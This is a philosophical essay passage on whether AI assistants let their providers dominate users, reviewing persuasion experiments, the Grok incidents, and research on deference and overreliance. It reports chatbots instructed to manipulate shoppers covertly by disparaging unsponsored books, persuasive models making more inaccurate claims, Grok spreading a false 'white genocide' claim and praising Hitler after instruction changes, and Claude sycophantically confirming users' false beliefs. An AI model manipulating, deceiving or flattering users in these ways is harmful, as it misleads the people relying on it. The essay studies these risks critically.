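### A chatbot that sells books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most participants. Among people using an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top, 22% chose one, roughly what chance would produce. Among those using a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 27% chose one. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to take sponsored books, 61% chose one. The five models tested were about equally persuasive.

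The chatbots effusively praised the sponsored books, but their success was most closely associated with disparaging the other books, either by adding doubts and warnings or by describing them briefly and blandly. They rarely made things up. This is the kind of misrepresentation Pettit has in mind, and only 22% of the people exposed to it said they had noticed any bias.

The researchers then varied how open the chatbot was. When they told it to hide its intentions, 15% of people noticed a bias and 41% chose a sponsored book. When they warned people in advance and labelled the books "Sponsored", 56% still chose one, not significantly fewer than the 61% who did so without a warning. The influence was weakest when the chatbot concealed it, which is awkward for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. A defender of that view could say that the label revealed the sponsorship but not that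 the chatbot was talking down the other books. That is plausible, but almost all salespeople hide some of their methods in the same way.

The persuasion did not seem to harm people much. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed what they had done, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points. The stakes were low, and people may be more careful when they choose a mortgage. On the other hand, a real advertiser would match products to customers, whereas the researchers chose which books to sponsor at random.

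Learning about an AI's hidden aims can also change how people feel about a longer relationship with it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion called Day, which had a hidden goal for each conversation. When the researchers revealed the goals, some participants felt more in control, while others no longer enjoyed Day because they could now see what was directing it. The study had too few participants to show which reaction is more common.

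In the book experiment, the power lay with whoever wrote the models' instructions. The same models described the books evenly until someone instructed them not to. In a commercial product, the provider or a business that builds on its model would write that instruction. The instruction raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by 34 points compared with the neutral chatbot, so it changed the choice of roughly one shopper in three. This falls far short of the power to make any given shopper buy any given book, but the chance of changing a shopper's choice is much higher than the tiny odds that led Benn and Lazar to play down individual complaints.

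### Nudges and the benevolent manipulator

The failure of the labels lends some support to Capasso's argument that openness is not enough to make an influence acceptable. Capasso writes about nudging, which means arranging choices so that people predictably lean one way, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. Enrolling people in a pension scheme unless they opt out is a nudge, and so is showing Amazon customers what other customers bought.

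Capasso separates manipulation from what Pettit calls invasion, which is interference that the affected person does not control. Manipulation always needs a justification, but it takes away freedom in the republican sense only when it is also an invasion. A digital nudge is an invasion if it works against the person's interests, distorts options that matter to them, exposes them to misrepresentation they don't control, or leaves them no way to check and resist it. Pettit thinks presuming consent to organ donation is not manipulation, because the default conveys information and distorts nothing that people value.

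A benevolent manipulator is therefore much like a kindly master, and telling people about the manipulator's power does not remove it. For this reason, Capasso wants institutions that let people contest nudges, whereas others have relied on disclosure and consent.

Suppose an assistant suggests a break after an hour of chat. Most users would approve, and on Capasso's account the suggestion is acceptable if users can switch it off and someone outside the provider can question how it works. But if the provider could quietly replace the suggestion with a plea to stay, users would depend on the provider's goodwill even while the suggestion helped them.

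It seems too strict, though, to treat any one of Capasso's conditions as enough for domination. A badly timed reminder may work against my interests, but if I can turn it off for good, it hardly dominates me. The conditions about control matter most. Capasso also defines manipulation as influence that leaves people unsure how or why someone is influencing them, so the mother at Christmas would not count as a manipulator.

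### Political persuasion

Researchers have run much larger trials on politics, where more is at stake than with e-books. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who talked to one of 19 models about political questions, for nine minutes on average. Afterwards, people in a typical group were about 9 points closer to the model's position on a 100-point scale than people who had no such conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by about 16 points, and by 26 if they had initially disagreed.

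Tailoring arguments with personal information about each user added less than half a point to AI's persuasive effect, although many people fear this method. AI was more persuasive when it made more factual claims, but the claims became less accurate as persuasion improved. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans. Conversations with a chatbot increased the share of people who would let illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, while a campaign video increased it by about 14. The comparison slightly overstates the chatbots' advantage, because the video lasted a minute at most.

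Trials about candidates tend to be closer to what campaigners want to know. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes one with more than 2,000 participants, in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. An experiment that measures only opinions may therefore be a poor guide to what people will do.

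The most recent trials compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but making the AI write at human length and speed did. AI also did better than professional fundraisers, persuading people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

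Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and it is harder to get voters to spend fifteen minutes of their own time typing about tax policy. An average shift of 10 points could also mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people changed their minds completely.

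These trials are good evidence that whoever controls a chatbot could steer many people at once, which is the trimmer firm's complaint on a larger scale. They offer some support for the baker's complaint, because a provider could try to steer the same user every day, though none shows the effect of doing so for a year. They don't show that any provider has used its ordinary assistant this way, since the researchers wrote the instructions.

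The models rarely refused those instructions. In the trials by Chen and colleagues, a model declined to argue its assigned side in only one conversation. Organizations other than the big companies can also build persuasive chatbots. In the 2025 trials, the researchers took a small model whose weights anyone can download and used a second model to pick out its most persuasive replies. The result was at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from the previous year. A campaign group could do the same, and a user who trusted the group's chatbot would have no provider to complain to.

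### When the persuasion is open and accurate

Suppose a provider announces that its assistant will try to persuade people to support a higher minimum wage. The assistant labels every such conversation, states only facts and stops when asked. Nearly half of the opponents change their minds, about the same rate as in the 2026 trials of AI persuasion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would not call this manipulation, because nothing is hidden. For Klenk, it would depend on whether the provider cares that people see good reasons or would have used bad ones just as readily.

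Accurate facts can still misrepresent an issue if they all favour one side. A barrister also selects facts, but the jury expects this and will hear from the opposing barrister. The user of an assistant may hear only one advocate, and it is the same assistant that gives them sensible advice on everyday matters. Pace may matter too, since AI wrote about 294 words per reply in the 2026 trials and the debaters about 54. The AI's longer replies may have left people less time to think of objections, or they may have left people better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues do not claim to know which.

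Suppose the provider also gives the other side's best arguments and lets people take their time. Then it seems wrong to call the persuasion interference. If people change their minds only when the evidence is good, the provider can't make them believe whatever it likes, so its will doesn't control theirs.

However, the experiments suggest that the evidence constrains persuaders less than this. Chen and colleagues had the same models argue for and against the same policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased support by about 26 percentage points among people who had opposed a policy, and reduced it by about 12 points among people who had favoured one. Both sides may simply have good arguments, as they often do in politics, and a talented teacher might manage the same. But the direction in which people moved depended on the model's instructions rather than on the state of the evidence.

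People were also very bad at spotting false claims. In the 2026 trials, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05). So the users in the minimum wage example would be unlikely to notice if the provider lowered its standards next month. The honest campaign does not interfere with them, but the provider may still dominate them, because it could use the same assistant to run a dishonest one with little risk of them finding out. The gifted persuader's neighbours, or a good teacher's pupils, are usually safer, since other people can overhear what is said to them and object.

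A provider that could only persuade honestly would still choose which causes its assistant helped. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could tilt a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. This would affect people who have never opened the app as much as it affects users, so the complaint belongs to citizens in general, who are supposed to have an equal share in controlling their government. Pettit already worries about the dominance of partisan media companies, and a company that argues with each voter in private is harder for other citizens to answer than one that publishes its arguments.

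## Relying on an assistant for what to believe

When an assistant argues for a higher minimum wage, the user can at least weigh the argument. More often, people ask a question and believe the answer. A gardener, for example, asks how late in the year she can prune a cherry tree and writes the answer in her diary. She learned most of what she knows about trees by taking somebody's word for it, so it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong.

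### Reasons that replace your own

An epistemic authority is a source whose word a person takes as a reason to believe something in place of their own assessment. The idea of replacing reasons comes from Joseph Raz's work on practical authority. When two neighbours ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute about a fence, the ruling replaces the points they were arguing about instead of being weighed alongside them. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea to belief, as Jäger (2022) explains in *Epistemic Authority*. She holds that an authority's believing something gives me a reason to believe it that replaces my other reasons. In her view, I should treat someone this way when I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing them than by working it out myself.

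Her main argument concerns track records. Suppose a doctor answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, you manage 70%, and your mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. If you always believe the doctor, you will be right 90% of the time. If you go with your own answer in a random half of your disagreements, you will be right only 80% of the time.

But people don't have to choose at random. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who calculated as a trainee pilot that he should fly part of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, said 5,500 feet would do and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński went along with him, but he may have had good reasons that the instructor hadn't considered. Someone who overrules an authority only in such cases might do better than 90%. Jäger also points out that good teachers don't want pupils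 to drop their own reasons and copy down the answer, because pupils need to see where their reasoning went wrong. Critics of Zagzebski therefore tend to prefer a "total evidence" view, on which an authority's word counts heavily but the listener's own reasons still count.

This dispute matters to republicans because a person's own reasons also help them notice when a source has changed. Zagzebski agrees that you should stop treating your doctor as an authority if the doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills. But if the doctor tells you to take four when the right number is two, you will notice only if you already have some idea of the right dose yourself.

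### Whether an assistant can be an authority

Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that AI systems can be epistemic authorities. On the usual definition, an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does, and many philosophers doubt that a language model knows or believes anything. Yet a user relates to an assistant much as a layperson relates to an expert. The user knows less, cannot follow how the answer was produced, and defers to it anyway. According to Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Hauswald considers three responses: denying that the assistant is an authority, granting that it has beliefs, or changing the definition, which is the one he chooses. On his account, deferring to a system means taking its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to settle what you believe. The outputs are suitable for this if they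 are reliably connected with the truth.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this makes a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. Mizrahi objects that if language models are "bullshit machines", which produce text without concern for whether it is true, their outputs do not deserve the respect we give to authorities. Mizrahi also objects that the models cannot take responsibility for what they produce. The complaint about bullshit seems weak, since a thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and we rightly believe its readings.

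The argument about responsibility is stronger. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. That may be too strict as a claim about justification, because a good track record is evidence regardless of who accepts responsibility. But users of an assistant often lack this kind of accountability, which patients have. A doctor has to answer for bad advice, whereas a provider that warns users to check everything controls the answers but declines responsibility for them.

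Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, also deny that AI systems can be genuine experts, and grant them at most a weak authority in some contexts. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, is more willing to call some of them authorities, but argues that their outputs should not replace the user's own reasons. A user who knows how accurate a system generally is may assume that it has already considered everything the user knows. Human experts also show that they may be wrong when they hesitate or contradict themselves, and Lange thinks AI systems lack such warning signs. The signs are more clearly missing in a program that reads X-rays than in a conversational assistant, which often expresses doubt, though not always at the right moments.

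Lange thinks users should generally defer to the system, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations: the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system probably did not consider. In ordinary cases this is close to the view Lange rejects, except that users have to keep watching for these situations, which takes effort and some independent knowledge.

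Jäger distinguishes being an authority from being believed to be one. The belief is enough to give power to whoever controls the source, so republicans don't need to settle whether assistants deserve that status. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises research reporting that some users defer to assistants almost completely.

### Harris's account of epistemic domination

In *Epistemic Domination*, the philosopher Keith Harris defines epistemic domination as one party's non-mutual capacity to control the evidence available to another. His main example is parents, who tell their children things, choose their schools and decide which books and websites they may see, while the children control very little of what their parents know. A couple who rely heavily on each other for information do not epistemically dominate one another, because the control is mutual. Each has a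 reason to be honest and would find it hard to deceive someone who supplies so much of their own information.

Epistemic domination comes in degrees. A teacher has some of it over a pupil, but only in certain subjects and for a few years. Domination usually shrinks as other people gain influence over the same person's evidence, so the teacher's influence limits the parents', unless the parents chose the teacher because of what the teacher would say. In a 2025 essay for the Blog of the APA, *On Epistemic Domination*, Harris adds that prominent media figures dominate their audiences only weakly, because audiences can easily turn to someone else.

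Harris shares Pettit's view that a power can matter even if nobody uses it, and a note in Harris's paper makes the connection, but their accounts differ greatly. Pettit is concerned with interference in choices, which includes misrepresenting the options, while Harris is concerned with evidence, whether or not any choice depends on it. Harris counts the power to withhold or select evidence as well as the power to lie. He also requires an imbalance of power. Lovett dropped that requirement because of the example of evenly matched gunslingers, but on Harris's account, evenly matched liars would not be a case of epistemic domination.

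The most important difference is that epistemic domination need not be wrong. Harris thinks some of it is unavoidable, since specialists control much of what the public can learn about their fields. He also thinks it can benefit the people subject to it if those in control are well informed and well meaning, as when parents keep bad information away from their children. This is compatible with Pettit's view that a kindly master still makes a slave unfree, because Harris is concerned with how well people come to know things and Pettit with whether they are free. A slave whose master taught him astronomy would know more about it but would still be unfree.

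Harris's definition also leaves out whether anybody checks the power. A teacher whose lessons are open to inspectors, parents and colleagues still has more control over the pupils' evidence than the pupils have over the teacher's, so Harris would still call this epistemic domination. A republican would judge the teacher's power by those checks. So when a provider controls much of what a user learns, it has a power worth worrying about, and a republican would then ask who can stop it from using that power as it likes.

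Harris describes the harms that may follow. People may form false beliefs, or hear so much misleading counter-evidence that they are no longer justified in believing something true. They may also become disoriented and not know whom to trust. Merely realising that someone else controls your evidence can cause this disorientation, even when that person is honest. A user who learned about an assistant's hidden instructions might start to doubt all its answers, including the good ones.

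### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, an assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network X, where people often ask it whether a claim is true. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its instructions to make it give a particular response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide*. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Musk had himself promoted. A baseball podcast got such an answer when it asked about a player's statistics, as 404 Media reported in *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

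When a user asked Grok why it was so obsessed with "white genocide", it replied that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, according to SpaceDaily. An assistant's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence, but xAI's statement largely confirmed this one. The company admitted that an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions had bypassed its normal review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised stricter checks on employees, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of the instructions. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder noted in *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

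The next failure came less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update accidentally restored some old instructions, and it stayed live for 16 hours, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI tested the instructions piece by piece and traced the behaviour to three passages, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two, which most reviewers would probably have approved, were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

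A few sentences of instructions therefore changed what Grok told a large public, on two occasions, within hours. Nobody outside xAI had to agree to either change, and in May the company's own managers apparently had not agreed to it. If their account is right, any employee who could get past the review had power over Grok's answers. The company's failure to control that power makes it no less of a problem for the people who rely on Grok.

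In Pettit's terms, whoever made the change in May interfered with people who asked Grok about South Africa, if the aim was to mislead them. The July update was not interference if it was an accident, but it showed how much a deliberate change could do. Instructions have limits. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through its instructions, but that the underlying model made this difficult (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025)). His remark also shows that a company's owner can personally adjust, in a few hours, the opinions that its assistant expresses to everyone.

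None of these reports shows that anyone believed Grok. Most people who asked Grok about baseball and got an answer about genocide must have concluded that it was broken. People caught both failures quickly because they were grotesque and public. xAI credited X users with helping it spot the July posts (Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025)). A slight slant in private conversations might have lasted much longer. Publishing Grok's instructions after the May failure did not prevent the July one.

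### Kreuder's argument

In *Grok, Is This True?*, Kreuder (2025) uses these incidents to argue that chatbots can dominate people. (He mistakenly dates the July posts to May.) Kreuder imagines a student who can afford medical school only because a rich uncle pays. The uncle is touchy and unpredictable, and may stop paying if the student displeases him. Even if he never does, the student's prospects depend on his moods. Kreuder thinks people who rely on a chatbot to find things out are in a similar position, because its owners could change its instructions at any moment. He concludes that the possibility of a misleading change reduces users' freedom, even if the owners never make one.

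The comparison with the uncle is not quite fair, because the student has no other way to pay, while someone who distrusts Grok can ask a different assistant within a minute. Kreuder tries to answer this by arguing that people who let a chatbot do their research gradually lose the ability to do it themselves, and so come to need chatbots. How far this happens is an empirical question, and losing that ability, like the gardener's loss of skill at pricing jobs, would not tie anyone to Grok in particular.

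Yet the student finds out when the uncle stops paying, while a chatbot's user may not notice that an answer is subtly slanted. Kreuder could therefore have a good argument without claiming that the chatbot is hard to leave.

The mere possibility of a change is still not enough to show domination. A newspaper could also start lying tomorrow, and if that were enough, almost anyone who relies on a source would count as dominated. Kreuder's examples are persuasive because the owner can act alone, many people use the tool to check facts, and the company's internal checks failed repeatedly. He also mentions reports that Grok was looking up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. If those reports are accurate, Musk's opinions were already shaping the answers.

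His conclusion is right about some users but exaggerated for others. Forming opinions is close to the core of Pettit's basic liberties, so controlling how someone does it is serious. But a person who occasionally asks Grok about a post and also reads two newspapers has given xAI very little power over what they think.

### A doctor, an encyclopedia and a search engine

A woman who wants to know whether she can safely take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets could ask her doctor, look in an encyclopedia, use a search engine or ask an assistant. She will probably have to take somebody's word for it whichever she chooses.

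An assistant's provider controls the wording of the answers a user gets, and can change it overnight for everyone, and possibly for her alone. By comparison, her doctor can change the answer only for the doctor's own patients, more or less one at a time. The printed encyclopedia on her shelf can't be changed at all. Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article for all its readers, but nobody can count on the edit lasting. A search company decides which pages she sees first but doesn't write most of them.

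The sources also differ in who would notice a change. A pharmacist may catch a doctor's mistake, and a medical regulator can investigate a complaint. Wikipedia keeps a public record of edits, and since all its readers see the same article, any of them can correct it for the rest. An assistant writes each user a fresh answer in private, and if two users get different answers, that may only be because they worded the question differently. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, considers how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new problem. But outsiders can put the same thousand questions to an assistant every week and compare the answers, which no one can do with a family doctor. A slant that affects everybody may therefore be easier to find in an assistant than in a doctor, though one aimed at a single user would be very hard to find.

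It also matters whether the user still consults rival sources. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues point out in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, while a chatbot holds a conversation. The list might show her pages from a hospital, a drug company and a crank side by side, so she can see them disagree. In March 2023, one of the researchers asked Google and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*. Google gave 1503 and ChatGPT gave 1802. Chatbots have become far more accurate since then, but a second source can still expose an error that neither source would reveal by itself. Heersmink and colleagues also worry that a smooth, humanlike conversation encourages more trust than the answers deserve.

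The contrast between a search engine and an assistant is fading, because Google now puts an AI-written overview above its list of results. The hospital's page is still there, but she has less reason to open it. A rival source she has not consulted gives her some protection, because she can turn to it once she becomes suspicious, but it cannot give her a reason for suspicion while it goes unread. Asking a second company's assistant would help her notice a problem. The two assistants might share a mistake if they learned from the same texts, but at least the same people would not control both answers.

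Her doctor may well have more influence over her than any of the others, and she may defer to the doctor most. She still has the least to fear from the doctor's power, because so many people can check it. She has more to fear from the assistant's power, even when its medical advice is just as good, because fewer people can check it.

### The words people think with

A provider might influence what people think without telling them anything false. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) argues that chatbots can impose a vocabulary of values. Monti draws on Jürgen Habermas and Charles Taylor, who hold that people work out what they want and admire in a language they share with others. When someone wonders whether leaving a job would be brave or selfish, "brave" and "selfish" come from a community that argues about how to use them. A chatbot uses the same words in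 millions of conversations, but it has no life of its own to interpret with them, and its developers can influence which words it favours.

Monti calls the danger "linguistic value capture", adapting an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. In Nguyen's account, a person starts with rich or half-formed values, an institution offers a simple version of them, and the simple version takes over. A runner who once enjoyed the woods may end up caring mostly about the number on her watch. Monti thinks a chatbot can capture a user's values without simplifying them, because it adapts its language to each user.

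Suppose a man asks an assistant whether to keep visiting his difficult father. It talks sensibly about boundaries and looking after himself, and never mentions duty or forgiveness. It tells him nothing false and removes none of his options. But he may not properly consider continuing to visit, because he has been thinking about the question in terms that offer few reasons to do so. If he asked his aunt, she might talk only about duty. Every adviser has some vocabulary, so he has little reason to object merely because the assistant has one.

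Monti makes a good republican argument by connecting the danger with Pettit's 1997 definition of domination. Companies and governments that build chatbots can filter out certain political opinions or styles of expression, and the public has no say in this. Monti's claim that chatbots add an arbitrary element by using the language of values erratically is less convincing, because Pettit does not use "arbitrary" to mean erratic. If anything, an assistant that switched between talking about duty and talking about boundaries would be bad at imposing either. The better evidence for Monti's worry is that developers can make a model speak from a point of view they choose.

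The paper makes a philosophical argument and does not measure whether people who use chatbots adopt their vocabulary. It is also hard to say when adopting that vocabulary would be a loss, since people have always picked up words from priests, novelists and therapists, sometimes to their great benefit. But those influences compete with each other, and people can answer back. Gädeke denied that language dominates us, on the grounds that every speaker helps to shape it. That argument would be weaker if a provider chose the words for a large share of a country's private conversations.

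### Trusting a source and controlling it

How much a user defers to an assistant is a separate question from how much power anyone has over what the user believes. A man who runs a downloaded model on his own computer might believe everything it tells him, but nobody can now change its answers, so nobody can use it to decide what he will believe next. He may be gullible and badly mistaken about, for example, the safety of a drug, but a republican has no complaint on his behalf unless the developer deliberately built a slant into the model before releasing it. Suppose his friend defers to nobody and compares everything she reads, but every source she can reach depends on a single provider. That provider still has a great deal of power over what she can find out.

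The republican complaint is therefore about someone's uncontrolled power over the source rather than the user's trust in it. But the more people rely on an assistant, the more its provider can influence their beliefs by changing it. If nobody believed Grok's posts, xAI could rewrite its instructions every hour without gaining any power over people's opinions. People who keep some reasons of their own for what they believe have a better chance of noticing such changes.

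Many users would do well to be more sceptical, but this would not reduce the provider's power, and some users can't do it. The nearly blind man has to rely on the assistant to tell him what is in his letters, and believing it less would not make him any freer.

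## What studies of overreliance measure

To test whether the nearly blind man believes his assistant too readily, researchers could compare what it told him with the text of his letters and count the mistakes he accepted. Overreliance, in this sense, means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would have been better. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude. Someone who distrusts an assistant may still copy its answer to meet a deadline.

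### Counting right and wrong advice

Suppose three people each ask an assistant the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and it answers 90 correctly. The numbers in this table are invented.

| User | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| Ben | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Cal | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

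Ana and Ben accept advice equally often, but Ana catches every mistake and Ben catches none. Cal accepts about half the advice he gets, whether or not it is correct. He accepts far less than Ana does, yet he still accepts half the mistakes. So the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether someone over-relies on advice.

Someone who accepted everything would overrely ten times but get 90 questions right, compared with 80 for Ben and 50 for Cal, who were both trying to be critical.

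The table also leaves out what Ben would have answered on his own. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. In 20 of them, people answered first, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answers. This design allows a stricter count, like the one in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which includes only cases where someone starts with the right answer and gives it up for the AI's wrong one. If Ben would have got eight of those ten questions wrong anyway, he overrelied twice by this count and ten times by the looser one. The experiments in the review divide about evenly between the two approaches. Two of them take what the review calls a "dominance view", which concerns only whether the AI's influence makes decisions better or worse, not domination in Pettit's sense.

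In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice three-quarters of the time, and people followed about 72% of its correct advice and 61% of its incorrect advice. The study also compared different ways of presenting the advice on screen. With one version, people accepted 68% of the correct advice and rejected 44% of the incorrect advice. With another, they accepted 77% and rejected 35%, so they followed more advice of both kinds without getting better at telling good from bad. Their overall score still rose from about 62% to 67% because the AI was usually right, and a company that looked only at that score would conclude that the second version had helped.

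Other attempts to reduce overreliance have had mixed results. According to Raees and Papangelis, making people stop and examine the advice helps, as does offering them a second opinion. Telling people the AI's level of uncertainty made no difference, and neither did some common ways of explaining its answers. Most of the experiments used members of the public or online workers, often on tasks they had no particular reason to care about, and seven used a simulated AI. People may check more carefully when their own money is at stake.

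Conversation is also harder to score than a yes-or-no question. An assistant may give arguments for both sides, or you may keep only two paragraphs of a letter it wrote. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the assistant's text survives in the final draft, how often people check its claims, and whether they get what they wanted. They would call it overreliance if someone relies on the assistant and doesn't get what they wanted. That seems too broad, since a patient can follow excellent advice and get worse anyway.

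### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in ordinary use, where few ask 100 questions with known answers. The study used a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

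They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. One of their examples is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might lead them to put jobs before wildlife when they care more about wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

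A transcript rarely shows a user's real values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of distortion. A conversation had severe potential for distorting reality if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. It had severe potential for distorting value judgements if the user systematically left moral questions to Claude, and for distorting actions if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence on the assistant, and treating it as an authority.

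Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on every scale, and a further step grouped summaries of similar conversations so that nobody had to read the originals. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ratings of 50 conversations, they matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation mild would manage it for all but the severe cases. In a separate check, the initial filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full rating would have called moderate or severe on some scale.

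Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distorting reality, 1 in 2,100 for distorting value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorting actions. Mild potential for each kind of distortion appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality.

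The falsehoods usually came from users. Claude enthusiastically agreed with them, and the users came back for more agreement. Users occasionally seemed to act on the result: in 0.048% of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% to have acted against their values, such as by sending an ex-partner a message Claude had written and then regretting it. One such user said that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may not go back and tell it.

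Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for trends in a different sample. They assessed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the increase was gradual and the researchers do not attribute it to them. People may have become more willing to discuss personal matters. Better models may also have given users fewer simple failures to complain about, so that personal conversations made up more of the sample.

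Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They did so less often when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. But users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave a thumbs-up more often than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

This makes satisfaction a poor test of whether an assistant is misleading people. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, who consistently said that using AI had made them more able to act for themselves. A user whom Claude had misled might well have said the same, but most of these users are probably right, since most conversations in the Claude sample showed no sign of a problem.

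Sharma and colleagues rate "disempowerment potential" by what the user and the assistant said to each other. If Claude gives balanced answers, the rating is "none", even though Anthropic could change Claude the next morning. The term sounds a lot like domination, which is also about what could happen. They explain it with an example that Pettit might have used, in which a doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their own health, so there is potential for disempowerment even if the doctor behaves well. A republican would say that the doctor's position creates the potential, however balanced the consultation.

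### Placing the assistant above oneself

Sharma and colleagues' scale for "authority projection", or treating Claude as an authority, comes closer to the republican worry about deference. They instruct the rating model to count only explicit statements that place Claude above the user, such as "you know better than me". A user who asks "Is this okay?" twenty times and follows every suggestion would not count without such a statement. Deferring to Claude about nutrition alone would be mild, repeatedly saying that its judgement is better than one's own would be moderate, and treating it as a master, a parent or a god would be severe.

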